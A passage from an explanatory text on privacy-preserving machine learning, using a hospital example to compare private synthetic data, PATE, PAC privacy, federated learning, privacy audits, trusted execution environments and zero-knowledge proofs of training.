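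Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, ran 14 attacks against 13 ways of producing a publishable table. Their attacker knew a few facts about a person, such as age and sex, and tried to fill in the rest. The choice of generator affected the risk far more than the choice of attack. Golob and colleagues also ran each attack on people whose records the generator had never used. Most attacks did nearly as well on them, so most of the success came from general patterns. Among the synthesisers, only the diffusion model memorised individuals, and the risk fell mainly on people with rare characteristics, a group that would include Elena. Differential privacy spread the risk evenly.

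*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that half of the leading vendors rely only on *similarity scores*, which are a weaker check. A typical score measures the distance from each invented row to the nearest real row, then compares the fifth percentile of those distances with the same figure for real records that the generator never saw. In a file of 10,000 invented rows, the fifth percentile is roughly the 500th smallest distance. An exact copy of Elena's record would be just one of the 499 closer rows, so it would barely change the score. The score is also computed exactly from the private data, so publishing it releases more information about that data.

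### A private synthetic table

The most successful private methods for tables measure a few small summary tables with noise and then invent rows that agree with them. One of the best is AIM, which Ryan McKenna and colleagues published in 2022. For the hospital it would work like this:

1. Start with noisy counts for single columns, such as age group, smoking and diagnosis, and build a rough statistical model of the patients from them.
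2. Use the model to predict every candidate summary table, such as smoking by diagnosis.
3. Pick a table that the model predicts badly, using a random choice that favours larger errors and so protects individual patients.
4. Count that table in the real records, add Gaussian noise and update the model.
5. Repeat until the privacy budget runs out, then draw invented patients from the model.

In the third step, AIM scores each candidate table r by

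w_r · (total error of the model's prediction − √(2/π) · σ · number of cells)

The weight w_r measures how much the table matters to the people who will use the data. The last term is the total error that the noise would add. Suppose σ is 20 patients, and the model's predictions for the four cells of smoking by diagnosis are wrong by 600 patients in total. Noise would add about 64, so the score is 536 times the weight. A table of exact age by district by diagnosis might have 8,000 cells and a total error of 6,000. Noise would add about 128,000, so AIM will almost certainly not select it.

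With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the hospital could measure about a dozen such tables if it used a fifth of its privacy budget to choose them. Steps 2 and 5 use only the noisy measurements, so by the post-processing rule the hospital can generate as many invented patients as it likes without further privacy loss.

Anything AIM doesn't measure may be missing from the result. If smoking raises the risk only for women over 60 with diabetes, two-column tables won't capture this. *CoRTeC* (2026) reports that methods of this kind miss such higher-order patterns and that the standard benchmarks don't test for them.

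A larger ε doesn't help much either. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) scored predictive models trained on AIM's output for five datasets, and raising ε from 1 to 5 improved the score by at most 0.03. Golob and colleagues attacked six private generators and found that attack success rose with ε up to about 10 and then hardly at all, because the small tables can't hold much detail about anyone. This result covers only today's attacks and these generators, and the formal guarantee at ε = 10 is still weak.

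Data holders already publish tables made with related methods. Ganev and De Cristofaro give the British and Israeli governments as examples, and *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) uses AIM to produce a version of behavioural health data that anyone can use.

### Private synthetic text

Because doctors' notes have no columns to count, the hospital could fine-tune a language model on them with DP-SGD and use it to generate new notes. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this when there are more than 10,000 private documents, because fine-tuning gives the best quality, even for text unlike the model's original training data.

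For smaller collections they recommend *Private Evolution*, which involves no training and never shows the private text to the language model. The hospital asks a public model to write several hundred invented notes. A separate program turns each real and invented note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and each real note counts as one vote for the invented note closest to it. The hospital adds noise to the vote totals, keeps the invented notes with the most votes, asks the model to rewrite them in different ways, and then repeats the vote.

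Each patient has one vote per round, so the sensitivity is 1. For ten rounds with a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each candidate's vote total needs noise with a standard deviation of about 12. With 10,000 notes and 500 candidates, the average candidate gets 20 votes, and the popular ones stand out from the noise. With 5,000 candidates the average is 2, and the noise hides which ones are popular. The method therefore works poorly for producing large datasets. It can also only select and vary text that the public model can already generate, and someone has to write a prompt describing the notes without having read them.

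Newer methods try to overcome these limits. *DP-RFT* (2026) uses the noisy votes as a reward for training the model that writes the synthetic text, and reports that this closes the quality gap with private fine-tuning on texts such as medical abstracts. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) adds noise to the numerical representations of the private texts and steers a different type of language model towards them. This method did better than both Private Evolution and private fine-tuning on two datasets, which are too few to show how well it would work on a hospital's notes.

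### Releasing only answers

The hospital can also keep its model and release one noisy answer at a time, which researchers call *private prediction*. The best-known method is PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017.

To use it, the hospital divides its patients into 100 groups of 100 and trains an ordinary model on each group, without noise. When a clinic asks about a new patient, all 100 models vote. Elena's record is in one group, so it can change only one vote, which takes 1 from one total and adds 1 to the other. If the hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 20 to both totals, each answer has ε = 2/20 = 0.1.

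The noise reverses an 83 to 17 vote about 5% of the time and a 55 to 45 vote 38% of the time. Later versions give no answer when the vote is close. The models are most likely to disagree about patients like Elena, since at most one of them was trained on a similar case.

Each answer uses up some of the budget. After 100 questions, advanced composition gives a total ε of 5.8, and at some point the hospital has to stop. It can avoid this by asking the models about a limited set of public patient records and training a "student" model on the answers. This training is post-processing, so the hospital can publish the student.

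Generating text uses up the privacy budget much faster, because every token counts as a separate answer. Some methods skip the training, put different private documents into many parallel prompts, and choose each token by a vote across the model's outputs. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that, at ε = 10, about 1,000 private examples yield only about 25 synthetic examples of 200 tokens each.

### A different guarantee: PAC privacy

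Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, propose a way to answer far more questions. They took 2,064 records, nearly all of them Wikipedia articles, and formed 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on each subset and secretly chose one subset as the real one. For each token, all 128 models vote, and the system adds noise to the vote of the model trained on the secret subset, in proportion to how much the models disagree. The models chose the same token about 83% of the time, and in those cases no noise is needed.

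Their guarantee limits *mutual information*, a measure of how much the released text reveals on average about which subset is the real one. If each token may reveal at most b, then after T tokens

attacker's chance of guessing membership ≤ ½ + √(bT/2)

With b = 2⁻³², a million tokens reveal at most 0.00023, and the limit on membership guessing is 51.08%. The model kept 74% of the accuracy gain from ordinary fine-tuning. At the same limit on membership guessing, PMixED, a private prediction method with a differential privacy guarantee, kept between 1% and 3% of its own possible gain after a million tokens.

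The limit of 51.08% matches what an ε of about 0.04 would give, but the two guarantees protect different things. Suppose the 64 models that saw Elena's note have memorised her diagnosis and the other 64 suggest a common one. The noise then makes the released word almost equally likely to be either diagnosis. An attacker can't tell whether the chosen subset contained her note, which is all that the 51.08% limit guarantees. But her diagnosis appears in about half the answers, and it would have appeared in none if the hospital had kept her note out of every subset. Differential privacy rules this outcome out because it compares the answers with and without her note in the hospital's data.

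Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani demonstrated the problem themselves by forcing half the models to produce a planted string. The system released the string about equally often whether or not the chosen model was in that half. The guarantee also depends on the hospital choosing the subset at random and keeping the choice secret. It limits only the average leak, so an individual answer can reveal more. The method might suit a company that cares only whether outsiders can tell which documents it used, but it doesn't suit patients' notes.

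### Federated learning

Several hospitals may want to train one model together without pooling their records. In *federated learning*, a server sends the current model to each participant, which trains it on its own records and returns the updated weights. The server averages these weights and starts another round.

The records stay where they are, but the model updates computed from them can reveal them. Take a simple model that multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability. For one patient, the gradient lists the prediction error times each measurement, then the error itself, which is the entry for the constant. Suppose Elena is 34, has a blood pressure of 140 and is ill, and the model gives her a 50% chance of being ill. Her prediction error is −0.5, so her gradient is (−17, −70, −0.5). Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives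 her age and blood pressure. An update from many patients mixes their gradients, which makes individual records harder to recover, but Talwar and colleagues cite many attacks by dishonest servers on common set-ups.

*Secure aggregation* hides the individual updates. Suppose three hospitals want to add the updates 3, 5 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. With secrets of 40, 17 and 9, the hospitals send 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, 5 − 40 + 9 = −26 and 2 − 17 − 9 = −24. Each number reveals nothing on its own, but the secrets cancel when the three are added, leaving the correct total of 10.

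The total can still leak private information. The second and third hospitals can together subtract their own updates from the total of 10 to recover the first's. A model trained on exact totals can also memorise Elena's data, as any other model can. So the participants have to clip their updates and add noise as well.

*Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes how Google applied this method to an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. Each phone clips its update and adds noise, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum. Memorisation fell by more than half in Google's tests, but ε was in the hundreds, which guarantees very little. A dishonest server could also defeat the protection by adding fake phones that leave out their noise. Google has since moved some of this work into trusted hardware.

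### Federated learning between institutions

In federated learning across phones, the privacy unit is usually the phone's owner. Across hospitals, hiding a whole hospital's contribution would take far too much noise, since there may be only five hospitals, and it is the patients who need protection. Liu and Smith (2023), in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning*, therefore suggest that each hospital run DP-SGD on its own patients with its own ε. Its updates are then private before they leave the hospital, so patients have to trust only their own hospital.

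Averaging the updates also averages out the noise. With five hospitals of equal size, its standard deviation falls by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. But the hospitals' patients differ, and one shared model may suit none of them well. Liu and Smith let each hospital k keep its own model w_k and add a penalty to its training error:

(λ/2) · ‖w_k − w̄‖²

Here w̄ is the average of all the models. With λ = 0 each hospital trains alone, and a large λ forces all the models towards a single one. In the experiments, a value in between worked best, and the best λ was larger with privacy noise than without.

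An entry using this method won a US–UK government competition by predicting infections in a simulated epidemic among 7.7 million people in Virginia. The entry used an ε above 500 and relied on tests by attackers instead of the formal guarantee.

Institutions have also trained models on real data this way. In 2021 Ittai Dayan and colleagues reported on a model that 20 institutions around the world had trained together to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. On average across the sites, its AUC was 16% higher than that of models trained at one site alone. In the MELLODDY project, ten drug companies jointly trained models on 2.6 billion confidential measurements of how molecules behave, and all ten improved their own predictions. Limiting what the finished model reveals about one patient still requires differential privacy with a modest ε.

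### Choosing a route

| Route | What leaves | Whom patients must trust | What is guaranteed | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-trained weights | One model | The hospital | A fixed ε, however people use the model | Accuracy, especially for rare cases |
| DP synthetic data | Invented records | The hospital | A fixed ε for every later analysis | Patterns that the generator didn't capture |
| Noisy voting (PATE) | A limited number of answers | The hospital | An ε that grows with each answer | Answers to questions that split the models |
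| PAC-private generation | Generated text | The hospital | A limit on guessing which records were used, averaged over a random choice | Protection for the content of a memorised record |
| Federated learning alone | Model updates and the final model | Everyone who receives either | No formal limit | Some accuracy if the participants' data differ |
| Federated learning with DP-SGD at each hospital | Noisy updates and the final model | The patient's own hospital | An ε for each patient | Accuracy, though less than if each hospital trained alone |

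If other clinics want the diagnostic tool, the hospital should publish weights trained with DP-SGD. The task is fixed, so the hospital can use its whole privacy budget on it, and the clinics never have to send their own patients' data to the hospital. With noisy voting, the hospital would have to stop answering the clinics' queries after a few hundred patients.

The hospital can't train a model for questions that nobody has asked yet, so if university researchers want to explore the data, it should publish a synthetic table made with AIM and say which summary tables it measured. Researchers could then look for patterns among the columns in those tables and ask the hospital to check an interesting one against the real records. The hospital would add noise to the result and count the check against a privacy budget reserved for this purpose. If it published both a weight file and a synthetic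 table with ε = 1, Elena's total ε would be at most 1.95, before any such checks.

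## How can outsiders check a guarantee about data they cannot see?

Suppose the hospital publishes its diagnostic model and states that ε is 0.95. An outsider can't tell from the model's weights whether the training program added the right amount of noise or none. Repeating the training would settle the question, but that requires the patient records, which the hospital withholds, and the random noise, which it has to keep secret.

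Brave, a browser company that helped develop one of the methods described below, gives two reasons why an institution's claim of differential privacy might be false. The institution may have deliberately weakened the privacy protection to get a more accurate model, or its code may contain an unnoticed bug.

### Turning an attack into a lower limit on ε

Differential privacy limits the share of cases that an attack can catch at a given false-alarm rate. A *privacy audit* uses this limit in reverse. The auditor attacks the mechanism, measures both rates and calculates the smallest ε that would allow them:

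ε ≥ ln((share caught − δ) / false-alarm rate)

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used this method on Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that another group had just released with its code. It recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵, beating earlier methods by a factor of 30.

The auditors took one image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in its corner. A test record like this is called a *canary*. They trained 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the canary. They guessed that a model had been trained on the canary whenever its loss on that image was below 2.64.

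| | Trained without the canary | Trained with the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Guessed "used" | 174 | 4,922 |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.174%, an ε of 0.21 would let an attacker catch at most 0.22% of the models trained with the canary, but this attack caught 4.9%. To allow for luck, the auditors replaced the two measured rates with cautious limits that had less than one chance in ten billion of being wrong. These put the share caught at no less than 4.491% and the false-alarm rate at no more than 0.274%, which gives

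ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.8

The true ε was therefore more than ten times the claimed one. The auditors traced the error to the batch size of 4,096. The program averaged the loss over the batch before clipping, which shrank each image's signal by a factor of 4,096. The noise was calculated as if the program clipped first and divided afterwards, so it was 4,096 times too small. Correcting the noise made the model much less accurate. The developers accepted the finding. Refuting their claim with 99% confidence would have taken only 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor.

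Audits can also get different lower limits on ε from the same attack. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested a faulty program that clipped the gradients only after averaging them. An audit based on the whole trade-off curve showed that ε was above 35, while one based on a single pair of ε and δ gave a lower limit below 10, which might suggest that some privacy was left.

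### Auditing with one training run

Training a large language model 1,000 times for an audit is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to do the audit with one run by planting many canaries in the training data at once.

An auditor could invent 1,000 patients and toss a coin for each to decide whether to add that patient to the hospital's file. The hospital trains its model once. The auditor then examines the model and guesses how each coin landed. When δ = 0, the guarantee caps the chance that any one guess is right at e^ε / (e^ε + 1), the usual limit for an attacker who starts out 50–50. This holds even if the auditor knows how all the other coins landed.

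At ε = 0.95 that limit is 72%. The auditor is then no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than a coin that lands heads 72% of the time is to reach that number of heads in 1,000 tosses. The coin gives 721 heads on average, and more than 745 less than 5% of the time. If the auditor gets 750 guesses right, they can reject the hospital's claim with 95% confidence. If they get 600 right, they can conclude with the same confidence only that ε is at least 0.30, which is consistent with the claim.

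The auditor can also abstain on doubtful cases and guess only about the patients with the most extreme scores.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 canaries. Planting them lowered accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

| Claimed ε | Lower limit from the audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

For these results, the auditors saw the weights after every training step and planted artificial gradients instead of photographs. Most outsiders would be able to plant only photographs and see only the final model. Auditors in that position got much weaker limits, and adding more ordinary training data weakened those limits further.

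Better attacks would close only part of the gap between an audit's lower limit and the true ε. Steinke and colleagues simulated a simple case with 100,000 records, in which each record's score was +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The true ε was 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the best lower limit they could get was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. Counting right and wrong guesses ignores how extreme each score was. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter limits by using the Gaussian shape of the scores.

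Canaries also interfere with each other. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) identifies this interference as the main barrier to precise one-run audits. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes canaries designed to avoid it. At a claimed ε of 10, they gave clearly higher limits than random or mislabelled images. At a claimed ε of 1, every type of canary gave a limit close to zero, so a patient would probably learn little from a one-run audit of a hospital that claims an ε of 0.95.

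A one-run audit can still find a serious bug. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tested a program that divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it, the same kind of mistake as in Backpropagation Clipping. Its method detected the bug at every claimed ε, while the method of Steinke and colleagues detected it only when the claimed ε was small.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

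Many audits overstate their findings. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that auditors often try several thresholds on the same results and report the highest lower bound on ε. Each threshold can give too high a bound by chance, so the highest of several is wrong more often than the stated confidence implies. Recalculating earlier audits with valid methods reduced their bounds by 5% to 93%. Uncorrected audits contradicted a correct guarantee up to four times as often as they should have.

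If an auditor chooses the threshold and calculates the limit from the same results, a regulator who relies on the audit could accuse a hospital that had done everything right. The simplest remedy is to use a separate set of results for each step. Tramèr and colleagues did this, discarding all the models they had used to pick the canary and the threshold. Steinke and colleagues reported the best of several settings and acknowledged that this reduced their confidence level.

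### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Tramèr and colleagues point out that failing to detect the checkerboard image would not have confirmed that the program was private, because the guarantee covers every possible record.

A dishonest developer can also defeat any audit that consists only of submitting datasets to a training program and inspecting the resulting models. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a developer can hide a backdoor in the program that these audits can't detect and that reveals the data to people who know about it. Passing any number of such audits therefore can't establish a differential privacy guarantee.

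Audits also need the cooperation of the organisation being audited. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidential-DPproof* that an auditor needs the intermediate model updates and some of the data for a good estimate. An outsider can't add invented patients to the hospital's file without the hospital's help.

### Testing the code

If the hospital publishes its training program, outsiders can look for mistakes without seeing any patient data. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates part of this search. The tool runs a program on an invented dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, feeding in the recorded noisy outputs instead of drawing new ones. The two runs should differ only in the numbers that go into the noise steps. If anything else differs,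 private data have leaked without passing through a noise step. If the inputs to a noise step differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the noise is too small.

Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise scaled for a sensitivity of 1. With three records the input to the noise step is 6, and with four it is 8. The difference of 2 exceeds the assumed sensitivity, so a tester can find the error in two quick runs, while an audit by attack might need thousands.

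Tests of 12 open-source libraries with one auditing tool found 13 privacy violations. One program removed extreme values from the data but then used the original data. Another ran two private steps on the same column and counted only one against the privacy budget. Opacus calculates its expected batch size from the exact number of records, which is private under the add-or-remove definition. That leak matters mainly for small datasets. The tool found no violations in Google's JAX-Privacy or in TensorFlow Privacy. Passing these tests does not prove that a library is correct, because the tool checks only the datasets that testers give it.

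Even perfect published code leaves open whether the hospital ran that code on its patients' records.

### Attested execution

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. It encrypts the data in memory so that the machine's operator can't read them, and it can produce evidence of which program is running. When a program starts, the processor calculates its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can compile the published source code, calculate the hash of the result and compare it with the signed one, a check called *remote attestation*.

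*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses TEEs to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Under Google's earlier federated learning system, phone owners could, with a lot of effort, inspect the software on their devices, but nobody outside Google could check what the server did.

The new system works as follows:

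1. Google's developers write the training program in Python. They publish it in a public log that outsiders can monitor, as part of an *access policy* that lists the programs allowed to read the data.
2. A phone gets an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs inside TEEs. The phone checks that the key service's software and the access policy are both in the public log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
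4. The key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE that is running a program named in the policy.
5. The program trains the model with differential privacy inside the TEE, sharing the work among other TEEs after checking their software. Only the results that the program chooses to release leave unencrypted.

The log prevents Google from showing one policy to phones and another to auditors. Uploaded data also expire because the key service deletes old keys, but Google describes this deadline as best effort.

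The key service also stops the operator from running the same training steps repeatedly. If Google could restart the program at will, it could average the results and remove some of the noise. Suppose the program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. The system lets the program resume from its saved state after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier round, because the program would then release the model from round 200 a second time.

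Fake phones can no longer weaken the noise, because the program inside the TEE adds all of it.

### What Google gained

Because the new system collects the uploads before training starts, the program can space out the uses of each phone's data evenly. After 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system had used some phones in up to 8 rounds, with at least 561 rounds between uses. The new system used each phone at most 3 times, with at least 1,822 rounds between uses. DP-FTRL, the correlated-noise method Google uses here, needs less noise when uses are fewer and further apart, so the noise multiplier for the same guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

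The new system also reached more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available over 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

Google then compared an English model from the new system with the one already in use, in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The paper measures privacy in zCDP, where smaller values mean stronger privacy. The table adds the equivalent ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, using the standard conversion ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)), where ρ is the zCDP value.

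| | Production model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| zCDP | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Equivalent ε | about 8.3 | about 4.7 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The researchers found no meaningful difference in typing speed or in how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. This is good evidence that outside verification doesn't have to make a product worse, at least for a small model. An ε of 4.7 is still well above the value of about 1 that Steinke recommends.

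### What Google's system leaves open

The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million weights, a hundredth as many as VaultGemma. The researchers say that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between machines. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead suggests using a TEE on an ordinary processor to monitor DP-SGD while unprotected graphics processors do the heavy calculation. The paper reports only a modest slowdown.

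Attestation shows which program ran, but someone still has to read the program and decide whether it is private, because a TEE would attest to an unsound program just as it would to a sound one. For example, a sample program in Google's paper, which only illustrates the interface, adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a sum. If one phone contributes 1 to that sum, then one time in 21 the published result is a number that would have been impossible without that phone, which would require a δ of nearly 5%.

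The hardware can also fail. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe the related system that Google uses for statistics. They assume that the chip manufacturer and Google don't collude, and they say the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as which parts of memory a program reads. Google's systems run on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX technology. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites several published attacks, including some that use cheap hardware fitted to the memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on one generation of AMD server chips that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys, which would let an attacker forge the evidence.

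Such failures matter more in the new system because phones now upload the training data, not just updates computed from it. A phone's owner can now check Google's server but has to rely on the chip to keep the data secret.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that analyses how people use AI features. In Google's Recorder app, it analyses transcripts from people who have agreed to share data. A language model inside a trusted execution environment sorts the transcripts into topics such as "notes to self" or "business meetings", and Google sees only noisy totals for each topic. The developers can change what they ask the model without weakening the guarantee, because the system adds noise to the totals afterwards.

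The announcement gives a user-level ε of 1. In the technical paper, Cheu and colleagues write that the system currently treats each upload as a separate privacy unit. The two descriptions agree only if each user contributes one upload to a result. Outsiders can at least investigate this, because Google has published the configuration.

### Proving the training without revealing the data

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the hospital convince an outsider that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it. The outsider relies on the mathematics of the proof instead of trusting a chip.

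The hospital first *commits* to its records, which fixes them without revealing them. Bell and colleagues use a method that works like this. Suppose the hospital commits to Elena's age, 34, and all sums wrap round at 1,009, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. The outsider picks two secret numbers, say 12 and 500. A cryptographic exchange gives the hospital the tag

500 + 12 × 34 = 908

The outsider doesn't learn Elena's age from the exchange, and the hospital doesn't learn the two secret numbers. To falsely claim later that Elena was 35, the hospital would need the tag 920, which it can't work out without knowing the secret number 12. Its chance of guessing the tag would be about 1 in 1,000, and real systems use numbers so large that guessing is hopeless.

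These tags can be added. If the outsider uses 12 and 300 for Frank, aged 71, his tag is 300 + 12 × 71 = 1,152, which wraps round to 143. The two tags add up to 1,051, which wraps round to 42. The outsider calculates 500 + 300 + 12 × 105 = 2,060, which also wraps round to 42. The match confirms that the ages add up to 105 without revealing either one. Multiplications need further messages, and proving that training was done correctly involves a very large number of additions and multiplications for every gradient.

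*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof of DP-SGD certifies, step by step, that the program clipped each record's gradient and added the declared noise. Some other proofs of training certify only that the finished model reaches a claimed score. These require much less computation for long training runs but establish nothing about privacy.

The hospital could choose noise that is close to zero. A standard solution is for both sides to supply random bits. The hospital commits to its bits, then the outsider sends its own, and the program combines the two sets to generate the noise. Because the hospital commits first, it can't steer the result. Its bits stay hidden, so the outsider can't subtract the noise. The proof also has to show that the program picked the batches at random, since the calculated ε depends on it.

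### The cost of a proof

Shamsabadi and colleagues used Confidential-DPproof to train a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy and a certified ε of 0.55 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which took about 100 hours. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) adds that the method requires the two sides to exchange a lot of data, because a proof of DP-SGD training is large.

Bell and colleagues reduced the computation that has to be proved by changing the training method. Checking that a solution is close to the best one is easier than finding one, because the average gradient at the best solution is zero. Their program solves a short series of problems, each on half as many records as the one before, and adds noise to each solution. The outsider checks only the solutions. For the hospital's 10,000 patients and a model with 10 weights, the proof would cover 10,000 gradients and 140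 noise values, compared with about a million gradients and 100,000 noise values for the hospital's DP-SGD run.

In one test, on a dataset about the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the proof took 3 hours on a laptop. The researchers estimated that the earlier approach would take about 100 hours. But the method works only for simple models such as logistic regression, whose training problem is convex (any local minimum is also a global minimum), so it doesn't cover neural networks.

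The tested version of the proof convinces only the outsider who took part. Anyone who knows the secret could forge tags, so a record of the exchange wouldn't persuade others. With a trusted public source of random numbers, the design can produce proofs that anyone can check.

### What each method asks the outsider to trust

| Method | What it can establish | What the outsider has to trust | Cost so far |
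|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy audit | ε is at least a certain value | That the hospital let the auditor test the real program | From one training run to many thousands |
| Testing the code | The code contains a particular mistake | That the hospital ran the published code | Low |
| Attested execution | A published program processed the data | The chip's design and manufacturer, and whoever reviewed the program | Special hardware, and models of up to 10 million weights at Google |
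| Cryptographic proof | Each step followed the stated algorithm on a fixed set of records | The cryptography, and the mathematical proof that the algorithm is private | From 3 to 100 hours for small models |

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can't detect a mistake in the privacy analysis itself. Cebere and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs show that a program matches its description, but not that the claimed ε follows from it. A hospital that shuffled its records could prove every step of the training and still report the much lower ε calculated for Poisson sampling.

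The proofs also don't show that the records are what the hospital says they are. For example, a flawless proof doesn't show whether Elena has one row in the file or five. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* treats authenticity as a separate problem and solves it with a trusted source that vouches for the data. The hospital could also train 20 versions of its model and provide a proof for only the last. Google's key service limits this kind of reuse by tracking what each program has already released, but a proof of one training run doesn't limit it.

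For a small logistic regression model, the hospital could feasibly produce a cryptographic proof that a regulator can check without seeing any records. For a neural network, attested execution is more realistic. In either case the hospital should also publish its code and invite auditors to attack the finished model, because an attack can expose an error in the privacy analysis that neither attested execution nor a proof would reveal.
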